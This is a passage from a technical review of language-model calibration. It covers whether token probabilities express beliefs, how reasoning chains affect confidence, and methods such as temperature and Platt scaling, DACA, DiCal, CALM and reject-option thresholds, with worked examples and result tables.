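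Post-training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, with their non-reasoning counterparts on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning were better calibrated than their counterparts. Models trained with only supervised fine-tuning were worse calibrated, as was DeepMath-Zero, which was trained with only reinforcement learning and had an ECE of 0.156, 0.042 higher than its counterpart's. The developers of these models used different data and different starting points, so the comparison can't show that combining the two stages caused the improvement.

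## The view that token probabilities are not beliefs

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Wagner and Abend argue that a post-trained model's token probabilities were never meant to measure truth. Most of the research described so far assumes that token probabilities should match how often a model is right. Wagner and Abend say that calling the mismatch a calibration failure is "a category error".

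### Three tasks with three ideal outputs

The three quantities that Wagner and Abend distinguish correspond to three tasks, each with its own ideal output: estimating a distribution of texts, choosing a response, and estimating the probability of an event. The third task is the hardest because the system has to learn about events from a sample of sentences.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best guesser says "heads" every time. Lowering its probability of saying "heads" from 100% to 60% to match the coin, then sampling its guesses, would reduce its accuracy from 60% to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. On this view, we should expect a good responder's output probabilities to look overconfident, and they don't need correcting.

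Different prompts can give the same model different tasks. A model of text should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" about as often as writers do. If it is asked which word is most likely to come next, it should answer "are" nearly every time. Hu and Levy compared the two kinds of prompt in 2023 and expected a perfect model to give identical probabilities for both, but Wagner and Abend think the probabilities would differ.

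On this view, the same reasoning applies to hedged answers. Suppose one model states a person's birth date without hedging, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time. The second model expresses its doubt in words, so sampling it repeatedly to see whether the date changes would not reveal that doubt.

The coin argument explains why current training produces overconfidence, but it doesn't show that one set of probabilities could never serve both accuracy and calibration. A system can assign 60% to "heads" and still always say "heads" if the software picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Wagner and Abend describe this arrangement themselves when they define a predictor as a decision rule applied to a distribution. Accuracy and calibration conflict only when the system is scored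 on random draws from its probabilities, as it is in reinforcement learning.

Good guessing also can't justify every mismatch between token probabilities and beliefs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it picked A in all 200 calls. Always picking A was not the best response, because the user had asked for a random draw.

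In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked a small Qwen model for a flip. The model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678, even though "tails" was the better guess. After they trained it with a reward for outcomes it had been producing too rarely, the probability fell to 0.041. Training can therefore reduce such errors, but 0.041 is still about eight times the correct value.

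### Competing wordings and uneven reports

Even in a perfect model of text, token probabilities would be hard to read as beliefs, because a fact can be worded in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, so the right option can get less probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but the order reverses if the first option is written "U.S. of A."

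Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", so that options don't score lower just because their wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, but lowered it from 74% to 63% on the easier half of ARC, another science test.

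Competition between wordings doesn't always change which option ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that it can't if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if the options get 55%, 20%, 3% and 2%, the remaining 20% could not lift the second option above the first. The model's confidence is less certain than its choice, because other wordings of the first option could bring the total probability of its meaning to anywhere from 55% to 75%.

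Adding up synonyms doesn't fully solve the problem, as Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, show with the question of whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. They ask how to get from token probabilities to a degree of belief in a proposition, and try three rules:

- **Take the probability of "Yes".** This leaves out "yes", "sure" and "absolutely".
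- **Add the synonyms.** Some probability still goes to irrelevant words, so the totals for "yes" and "no" don't add up to 1.
- **Divide by the total for "yes" and "no" answers.** Xie and colleagues use a version of this rule. It ignores words like "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim.

It is unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one degree of belief. Models also give different probabilities when the question is reworded, and there is no rule for deciding which wording reveals the belief.

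Texts also report the world unevenly, as in the earlier example of green bananas. Wagner and Abend give another example, based on a 2022 survey in which about 80% of American adults said that the Earth is round, 10% said that it is flat, and 10% were unsure. A model that reproduced these opinions by sampling would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that most people disagree. Its probabilities would be a poor guide to the shape of the Earth, even if they described the population's opinions accurately.

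### When the model reasons before answering

In a reasoning model, the probability of the answer token depends on the chain of thought as well as on the question.

Suppose we sample ten chains for the same question. Six end in answer A and four in answer B, and each chain gives its own answer a probability of 99%. Anyone who looks at a single response sees 99%. To find the model's overall probability of A, we have to average over the chains, as in the formula from *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025):

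P(A | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(A | question, chain)

If each chain leaves 1% for the other answer, this comes to 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, or about 60%. This estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points because there are so few chains. The probability of A when the model answers without reasoning is a third number, which could differ from both.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related distinction between uncertainty about the question and uncertainty about the final answer given one particular chain. The 99% could accurately describe what the model will write after that chain, but here it is far too high as a probability of being correct. A and B can't both be right, so at most six of the ten answers are correct, even though the model gives each one 99%.

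Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, observed this effect in models that answer questions about images. Reasoning tended to raise the probability of the final answer whether the answer was right or wrong. Confidence was lower with longer chains, so length was not the cause. Welch and colleagues suspected that the chain usually determines the answer before the model formally gives it, which leaves little uncertainty in the final tokens.

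To test this, they took 3,900 chains that mentioned the final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. They measured how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one.

| Text the model saw before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0.498 |
| Question and full chain | 0.141 |
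| Question and chain, random words blanked out | 0.210 |
| Question and chain, answer blanked out | 0.475 |

Blanking out the answer restored most of what the chain had removed, but blanking out as many random words did not. This is strong evidence for the explanation, at least on this set of questions. On a set of visual mathematics problems, random blanking also did considerable harm, probably because it erased steps needed to solve them.

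### Having the model write the probability

Wagner and Abend propose asking the model to write the probability as part of its answer. They call this second-order prediction, because the model's output is a distribution over outcomes. For the coin, the best response is "60% heads". A good responder should write that every time, so its tokens can have a probability near 1 while the answer expresses the right amount of doubt. This removes the conflict between accuracy and calibration, because the accurate response is now the true probability.

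This also avoids competing wordings, since the figure refers to the event rather than to one description of it. Training can reward the figure directly with a proper scoring rule, as Bereket and Leskovec did in their gene experiments.

Jang and colleagues provide some evidence that models can state distributions they fail to sample from. GPT-4o gave the right figures when asked to describe the 70/30 distribution instead of drawing from it, but this is a weak test because the prompt had already stated those figures. A better test used 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys of Americans. Jang and colleagues had the model play 100 different respondents and pooled the answers, then asked it directly for the distribution of answers. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences from the real survey distribution, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. Role-playing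 gave an error of 0.46, and asking directly gave 0.22.

Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method" in the conference abstract. They make a weaker claim, which is easier to defend, in the preprint of May 2026, where they call it "a theoretically sound method" and make an exception for separately trained probability estimators.

They concede that current models often write poorly calibrated probabilities, and that listing every possible outcome with its probability is impractical for long outputs such as stories. They regard both as limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, which better models could overcome. They suggest that a language model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model and calculate the probability from it. By contrast, they argue that token probabilities are trained toward the wrong target, and that fixing them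 would require different data or a different loss.

This contrast is somewhat overstated, because ordinary preference training has the wrong target for written probabilities too. Leng and colleagues found that their reward models favoured high confidence ratings. Token probabilities and written probabilities both need a suitable reward, but it is easier to supply one for written probabilities because a proper scoring rule can score the number in a single response.

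A model's written confidence doesn't directly reveal a belief either. Keeling and Street point out that the model samples this number like any other text, so it might write 75% once and 90% the next time. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) recommends written confidence but cautions that its analyses do not prove that the number is the true probability that the answer is correct. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but find the evidence inconclusive.

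### Base models can be calibrated over meanings

The strongest evidence against rejecting output probabilities in general comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer and did not split the probability between them. They took the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

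They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, using models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO.

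The explanation extends the argument of Błasiok and colleagues that training should find any easy adjustment to a model's probabilities that lowers the loss. Here the adjustment would have to change the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, but the model writes one token at a time. To lower the probability of every wording of "Paris", it needs an estimate, from the first token, of how likely it is to end up giving that answer.

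Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict calibration over meanings when a base model can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, even if it can't identify the correct one. They prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such improvement left, but the claim that training finds every easy improvement remains a conjecture. To test the prediction, they trained small add-ons to forecast the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics problems. Models whose answers were easier to forecast were better calibrated.

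Reasoning breaks the condition, because the model usually can't predict which answer a chain will reach. When base models reasoned through the school mathematics problems, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the chains didn't reach it. If the ten chains in the earlier example behaved like this, A would be correct nearly every time despite its 60% share. Wagner and Abend make a similar point about groups of people. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The overall probability of an answer is therefore a better summary of what the model will say than the 99% from one chain, but it isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is true.

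These results are compatible with Wagner and Abend's theory, which allows output probabilities to match the world when texts report outcomes accurately. People who write down answers to trivia and mathematics questions mostly know them. The match is less likely where texts are a poor record of events. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* tested 17 models on prediction tasks built from US census data and found that base models consistently overestimated the uncertainty of the outcomes, while instruction-tuned models underestimated it.

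### Useful scores that are not beliefs

In the same census tests, the models' probabilities were badly calibrated but still strongly predictive of the outcomes, which supports a more practical reply. A bank can use a credit score without supposing that it expresses anyone's belief, and a user can treat token probabilities the same way, provided that someone checks them against known outcomes.

Keeling and Street accept that calibrated numbers can be useful whether or not they reflect beliefs. They doubt that researchers want only useful numbers, since many who measure confidence say they want honest models, and an honest model has to report its own uncertainty rather than imitate a well-calibrated speaker. Such imitation would still be good enough for deciding which answers to check.

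Wagner and Abend's argument implies a limit on this use. A perfect responder would give its best guess a probability of 1 on every question, however hard, so its probabilities could not help users decide which answers to trust. Real models fall short of that ideal, which is why GLM-4's probabilities could still separate right answers from wrong ones on HellaSwag. But where a model returns a confidence of exactly 1.0, as GPT-4o did on many MMLU questions, no confidence threshold can separate the errors from the correct answers.

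## The view that the probabilities can be rescaled

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that dividing an RLHF model's logits by 2.5 corrected most of its miscalibration. The model's probabilities had looked badly miscalibrated, but this same adjustment made them fairly well calibrated on three separate tests. The researchers were mainly studying base models and added the RLHF model as a quick experiment.

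This would make sense if RLHF had only sharpened the base model's distribution, the one case in which adjusting the temperature reverses the distortion exactly. Kadavath and colleagues pointed to a similar pattern in earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a low temperature. They also warned that "more intensive RL training might distort calibration in ways" that no temperature adjustment could repair.

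On this view, the probabilities a post-trained model gives its answers are too high but still informative. Anyone with a few questions with known answers can use them to correct the probabilities.

### Temperature scaling step by step

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method for image and text classifiers. It has four steps:

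1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not seen in training.
2. Record the model's logits for the possible answers to each question.
3. For a trial temperature T, divide every logit by T, apply the softmax function, and compute the average log score of the correct answers.
4. Keep the T with the lowest average, and use it for all later questions.

The corrected probability of option i is

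qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. With two options, a confidence of 98% means that the logits differ by log(0.98/0.02), or 3.89. Dividing by a T of 2.5 reduces the difference to 1.56, which gives a confidence of 83%. The same T lowers 99.9% to 94%, 90% to 71% and 60% to 54%, and leaves 50% unchanged.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions with 98% confidence each and gets 83 of them right. The average log score, which fitting minimizes, is 0.68 at T = 1, 0.46 at T = 2.5 and 0.51 at T = 5. The minimum is at about T = 2.45, where the confidence is exactly 83%. Because the log score is proper, fitting finds the temperature that makes confidence match accuracy, if one exists. If the answers had a range of confidences, T would be a compromise among them.

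A hundred questions are enough for a rough correction. An accuracy of 83% measured on 100 answers has a standard error of about four percentage points, which puts the temperature T between 2.0 and 2.9. Computing T takes a fraction of a second, and applying it changes neither the model's weights nor its choice of answer. Users can apply T just to the confidence readings and still generate text at the usual temperature.

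### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of a method that John Platt published in 1999 for an older kind of classifier. Platt scaling applies to yes-or-no predictions and fits two numbers, a and b:

q = σ(az + b)

Here z is the logit for "yes" and σ is the S-shaped function from the DPO loss. The number a multiplies z, as 1/T does in temperature scaling, and b shifts every prediction in the same direction. Platt scaling can therefore correct a model's bias toward "yes", which temperature scaling cannot, and it needs only slightly more data.

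Both methods assume that the distortion has a particular shape, but histogram binning does not. It sorts held-out answers into bins by confidence and replaces every confidence in a bin with the bin's accuracy. In the 100-question example from the first section, it would change 95% to 75% and 65% to 60%. It can correct a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, but every bin needs its own data. Measuring an accuracy of 75% with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 470 answers, so ten bins need about 4,700. All answers in a bin also end up with the same confidence, so the user can no longer rank them.

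Isotonic regression learns the bin edges from the data instead of fixing them in advance (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). Its only constraint is that the corrected confidence can never fall as the original confidence rises. If three neighbouring groups of equal size, ordered by increasing confidence, had accuracies of 60%, 55% and 80%, it would merge the first two and give them both a confidence of 57.5%. The resulting step function can follow almost any rising curve, but it can also fit the noise in a small sample.

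More flexible methods don't always do better. The table gives some of the calibration errors, in percent, that Guo and colleagues measured. Matrix scaling, the most flexible method they tried, lets each corrected logit depend on all the original logits.

| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram binning | Isotonic | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
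| Bird photographs, 200 species | 9.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 21.1 |
| News articles, 20 topics | 8.0 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

With 100 classes, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters to fit, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 held-out photographs. The method overfitted to them and left the classifier worse calibrated than before. When they fitted a separate temperature for each class, the values were nearly equal, so a single temperature was enough. The results for the text classifiers in the last two rows are less clear-cut, since binning did slightly better than temperature scaling on both.

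None of these classifiers had been through preference training. They became overconfident by fitting their training data too closely, and reward-based training might not distort probabilities in the same simple way.

### Biases towards labels and positions

A temperature treats all options alike, so it can't correct a model that is biased towards option A, or the word "positive", whatever the question. In 2021 Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a remedy for GPT-3 called contextual calibration. They gave the model its usual prompt, but replaced the question with a meaningless input such as "N/A". Any remaining bias towards a label had to come from the prompt or the labels themselves. They divided each label's probability on the real question by its probability on the meaningless input, and normalised the results. Holtzman and colleagues' correction for rare wordings, described in the previous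 section, works in much the same way.

Suppose a model would give the better of two options 62% based on content alone, but it adds 1 to the logit of whichever option comes first. It then gives the better option 82% when that option comes first and 38% when it comes second, so it picks the wrong answer in the second case. On a blank question, it gives the first option 73%. Dividing each option's probability by its probability on the blank question, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, returns the better option to 62% in both orders. Unlike temperature scaling, this correction can change the model's answer, so it can improve accuracy as well as calibration.

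Another approach is to ask the question several times with the options in different orders and average the probabilities. In the example, the average of 82% and 38% is 60%, which is close to the right figure, and the method needs no blank input. Researchers call one version CAPE, for calibration via augmented prompt ensembles. The approach requires several runs of the model per question.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, list several later methods for removing prompt-induced bias and distinguish them all from calibration in the strict sense. A model with no preference for any position can still be 98% confident in answers that are right 83% of the time.

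### Temperatures that vary with the input

The best temperature differs from task to task. When He and colleagues tried a fixed temperature of 2.5 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, they called it a strong baseline but found that the best value could vary widely among their seven tasks. An assistant that answers questions about law, cooking and programming in one conversation would need a different temperature for each subject.

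Two methods from 2024 predict the temperature from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its logits. Thermometer trains a small extra network on labelled questions from many tasks, then uses it to choose a temperature for a new task that has no labels. Adaptive Temperature Scaling predicts a separate temperature for each token.

A varying temperature can also change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives 98% on one question and 95% on another, and the extra network chooses temperatures of 3 and 1.5. The corrected confidences are 79% and 88%, so the second answer now ranks above the first. Whether the new ranking is better depends on what the network has learned, because the network is now itself a predictor of correctness and needs labelled training data.

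### The base model as a reference

Labelled questions are expensive in fields such as medicine, where only experts can write the answers. He et al. used only five per task, which they thought realistic, and ordinary temperature scaling often failed because a model can get all five right by chance. A model that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of doing so. When it does, the log score keeps improving as the temperature T approaches zero, so the scaling makes the model completely certain.

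They fitted the post-trained model's probabilities to those of its base model instead of to the labels, choosing the T that minimised the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions. A label only shows which option is correct, whereas a well-calibrated base model gives a useful probability for every option. Of the methods they tried, only this one improved calibration on every task, but it requires access to the base model and works only where that model is calibrated.

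Fitting to the base model causes problems when the two models prefer different answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* that fitting on all questions, including these, could make a post-trained model strongly underconfident.

In an invented example, a base model and a post-trained model answer 100 two-option questions. The base model always gives its answer a probability of 80% and is right on 80 questions. The post-trained model always gives its answer 98% and is right on 84. They agree on 80 questions, and 72 of those shared answers are correct. On the other 20, the post-trained model is right 12 times. The base model gives the post-trained model's answer 80% when they agree and 20% when they disagree, so the temperature is fitted to match an average probability of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. The fitted temperature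 is 5.2, which lowers the post-trained model's confidence to 68%, although its answers are right 84% of the time.

The base model's 20% is a poor guide because it doesn't reflect what the other model learned in post-training. With two options, a disagreement on its own pushes T to infinity, because raising T moves the post-trained model's probability down towards 50% but never below it. Luo and colleagues state this result for any number of options, but with three or more, a finite temperature can still be best, for example when both models rule out the same options.

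Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), leaves out the disagreements when fitting T. In the example, this gives a temperature of 2.8 and a confidence of 80%, four percentage points below the true accuracy instead of sixteen. Luo and colleagues compared DACA with CAPE and with ordinary temperature scaling on MMLU, fitting a separate temperature for each of its 57 subjects. The figures are average ECEs in percent.

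| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | CAPE | DACA | Temperature fitted to labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 13.9 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 8.4 |

DACA did better than fitting to labels on three of the four models, presumably because each subject has few labelled questions. The remaining errors may be partly noise. If a subject has 250 test questions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would produce an average gap of about seven percentage points between confidence and accuracy for a perfectly calibrated model that is right 75% of the time.

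OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used base models from other developers. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 21.2% to 7.0% with Google's Gemma-3-12B as the reference, and to about 8% with models from Meta and Alibaba. A much smaller model from another developer can therefore serve as the reference, as long as its confidence tends to be lower on harder questions. The method does not depend on recovering the probabilities that the model had before post-training.

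DACA also provides some evidence on Kadavath and colleagues' warning about heavier training. Luo and colleagues applied it to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same medical questions. The ECE was 14.9% for the version with only supervised fine-tuning, 25.1% for the version that also had DPO, and 25.2% for the version that had RLVR after DPO. DACA reduced these errors to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%. Most of the extra miscalibration came with DPO, and one temperature per model removed most of it. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and the RLVR stage was modest compared with the training of a dedicated reasoning model.

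### Open-ended answers

For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues asked both models whether the post-trained model's answer was correct and rescaled the probability of "Yes". On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this lowered the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 31.0% to 5.2%.

*BaseCal* (2026) describes a more direct approach, which runs the post-trained model's answer through the base model and uses the probability the base model assigns to that text as the confidence. Running two models for every answer takes a lot of compute, so a second version trains a small add-on that converts the post-trained model's final hidden states into an estimate of the base model's. In all three model families tested, the base models were better calibrated than their post-trained versions on free-form questions.

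Disagreements between the base model and the post-trained model can cause the same trouble here. When only the post-trained model can answer a question, the base model will give the correct answer a low probability. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the base model's confidence did worse than self-consistency, the share of repeated samples that agree, for all five Qwen3 models tested and on all five datasets. Qwen3 models reason before they answer, and they may solve many problems that their base models would get right only by chance. So a base model is probably a good reference when the answer is a recalled fact, but a poor one when the answer has to be worked out.

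### Inflated confidence and changed reasoning

DACA fits the temperature only on answers where the models agree, but then applies it to every answer. In the invented example, every answer ends up with a confidence of 80%. The answers are right 90% of the time when the models agree and 60% of the time when they disagree, so the model is underconfident by ten percentage points on the first group and overconfident by twenty on the second. The ECE over all the answers would be only 0.04, because the two errors largely cancel. It would be 0.12 if it were computed separately for each group and then averaged, weighted by group size.

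Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiCal*, whose first version named its method Dual-Align, address this problem by looking inside the models. A language model computes its output in a series of layers, and researchers can turn the state after any layer into a provisional prediction. The Dual-Align version distinguishes two effects of post-training:

- **Confidence drift.** Both models work their way to the same answer through similar provisional predictions, but the post-trained model ends up more certain of it.
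- **Process drift.** The provisional predictions separate partway through, and the post-trained model reaches its answer by a different route.

For each question, Dual-Align finds the layer at which the two models' predictions move apart most sharply. It then fits one temperature to two goals, bringing the final probabilities close to the base model's, as in the earlier methods, and making the post-trained model's predictions after that layer match the base model's in how settled they are. The balance between the goals depends on how far the provisional predictions diverge.

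| Post-trained model | ECE uncorrected (%) | DACA | Dual-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.3 | 11.0 | 9.2 |

On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the error was 5.1% with DACA and 2.4% with Dual-Align. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best temperature found using labels gave an error of 1.5%, and Dual-Align closed most of the gap to that figure. Neither method made a large difference on Qwen2.5-32B.

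Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On Llama-3.1-8B, matching only the final probabilities left the ECE at 10.3%, hardly better than no correction. Matching only the later layers reduced it to 6.1%, and the full method reduced it to 2.9%. Choosing the right layer seems less important. In a separate comparison, always starting three quarters of the way through the network gave an ECE of 2.8%, and choosing the layer for each question gave 2.4%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

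The later version, DiCal, replaces the single temperature with two, one for when the models agree and one for when they disagree. To set the second, it estimates how likely it is that one of the two models' answers is correct and, if one is, how likely it is to be the post-trained model's. It takes the first estimate from the base model's probabilities and the second from how strongly the layers after the split support each answer.

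Suppose a question has four options, and the base model gives 45% to its own answer and 25% to the post-trained model's. The shortlist of these two answers then has a 70% chance of containing the correct one. If the later layers split the probability 60 to 40 towards the post-trained model's answer, the target confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. DiCal lowered the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B on MMLU from 13.8% to 0.7% without changing any answers. Luo and colleagues also propose a version of ECE that is calculated separately for questions where the two models agree and questions where they disagree, so that errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

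### Retraining the model around the correction

Jin and colleagues doubt that any single temperature can work for a general-purpose assistant, because a temperature fitted in one field often fails in another. They suggest changing the model's weights so that one adjustment works more widely. Their method, CALM, uses bilevel optimisation, which solves one optimisation problem inside another.

The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to give correct answers a high probability, except that each token in the vocabulary has its own temperature and shift, the latter similar to Platt's b. The outer problem is to choose the temperatures and shifts that make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. An exact solution would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives.

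Jin and colleagues trained four models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Jin and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, but Mistral lost eight percentage points of accuracy as its calibration improved, and temperature scaling never lowers accuracy. When they had labelled questions of the same kind as the test, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM on all four models, for example 0.022 against 0.175 on Llama. The case for CALM therefore depends on how well it generalizes to new kinds of question.

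The outer objective also has a conceptual weakness. It makes an overconfident model less confident by spreading out the predictions, but it sets no stopping point. Jin and colleagues argue that as the predictions spread, confidence should at some point match accuracy. To find that point, they tried a range of settings and kept the ones with the lowest ECE, which still requires labelled answers.

### Forecasts that need to move outwards

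Some probabilities are underconfident. When Kadavath and colleagues asked base models whether their own answers were true, without giving solved examples first, the probability of "True" was typically close to 50%. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models can also be underconfident on school mathematics when they reason before answering. The remedy is a temperature below 1. With T = 0.5, 60% becomes 69% and 40% becomes 31%.

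Averaging is a common source of underconfidence in forecasting. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, each sees a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%, but the average is still 70%. Forecasters who pool opinions often move the average further from 50% for this reason, but the right amount depends on how much of the evidence is shared. If all three had read the same news article, 70% would be correct. The AIA Forecaster, an automated forecasting system from 2025, combines several forecasts for each event and applies statistical corrections for the biases of language models.

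A model can give many forecasts near 50% and still be overconfident, in which case the correction should move its probabilities towards 50%, not away from it. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023), a blog post, reports GPT-4's forecasts on 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Many of the forecasts in the post's sample are exactly 50%, but the model was overconfident overall. Events to which it gave 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events to which it gave 80% happened 60–75% of the time.

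We can work out a Platt correction by hand from the midpoints of those ranges. The logits of 20% and 80% are −1.39 and 1.39, and the logits of the observed frequencies, 37.5% and 67.5%, are −0.51 and 0.73. The line through these points has a = 0.45 and b = 0.11, which is equivalent to a temperature of 2.2 and a slight shift towards "yes". The correction moves a forecast of 50% only to 53%, and temperature scaling alone would leave it unchanged because the logit of 50% is zero.

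In many of these cases GPT-4 probably had no relevant information, since some questions concerned the personal plans of Manifold users. One of dynomight's readers pointed to a 2023 forecasting tournament in which GPT-4 did not do significantly better than always forecasting 50%. Rescaling such forecasts in either direction can't improve them much.

### What a single temperature cannot change

With two options, the corrected confidence always rises with the original confidence, so using a single temperature can't change the AUROC. Platt scaling of a confidence score can't change it either if the slope a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two scores.

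With three or more options, a single temperature can change how questions rank by the probability of their top answer. Suppose a model's probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% on one question and 48%, 47% and 5% on another. At T = 2.5 the top answers get 40% and 42%, so the second question overtakes the first. This happens because a higher temperature raises small probabilities the most, and the first question has two sizeable rivals to the top answer while the second has only one. The reordering is a side effect of the rescaling and uses no information about whether either answer is correct.

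Luo and colleagues kept only the answers above a confidence threshold, using thresholds from 55% to 95%, and found that these answers were more accurate after correction with DACA. But DACA lowers the model's confidences, so fewer answers pass the same threshold. A user of the uncorrected model could get much of the same gain by setting a stricter threshold, provided that the model's confidences have not been rounded to 100%.

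A correction can rank answers better only if it uses information beyond the model's final probabilities. Thermometer and Adaptive Temperature Scaling use hidden states, and DiCal uses the model's agreement or disagreement with a second model.

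## The view that a ranking and a threshold are enough

A user deciding which answers to accept needs only a score that ranks better answers higher and a well-placed threshold. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1950s, often under the name "reject option". Their approach suits post-trained models because anyone with enough graded answers can look for a good threshold, even if the model's confidences are all far too high.

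### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when to abstain if the true probability that each answer is right is known. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs d. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the system should abstain whenever 1 − p exceeds d. For example, if a lawyer's check costs $20 and an error that reaches the client costs $400, d is 20/400, or 0.05, and the lawyer should check every answer with more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

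In practice, users have to use an estimate of p, as Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) note in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. In the 100-question example from the first section, 15 of the 60 answers with 95% confidence are wrong, and so are 16 of the 40 with 65%. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0.2 for an abstention, Chow's rule accepts the 60 answers, because their estimated chance of error is 5%, and withholds the other 40. The total loss is 23, with 15 from errors and 8 from abstentions, compared with 20 for withholding all 100 answers.

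Rescaling the confidences to 75% and 60% would lead to the better decision, but so would adding up the losses on the marked answers. The total loss is 31 for accepting everything, 23 for accepting only the more confident group, and 20 for accepting nothing. Comparing these totals doesn't require knowing what the confidences mean. If a score ranks answers by their true chance of being right, some threshold on it reproduces Chow's decisions, whatever the score's scale.

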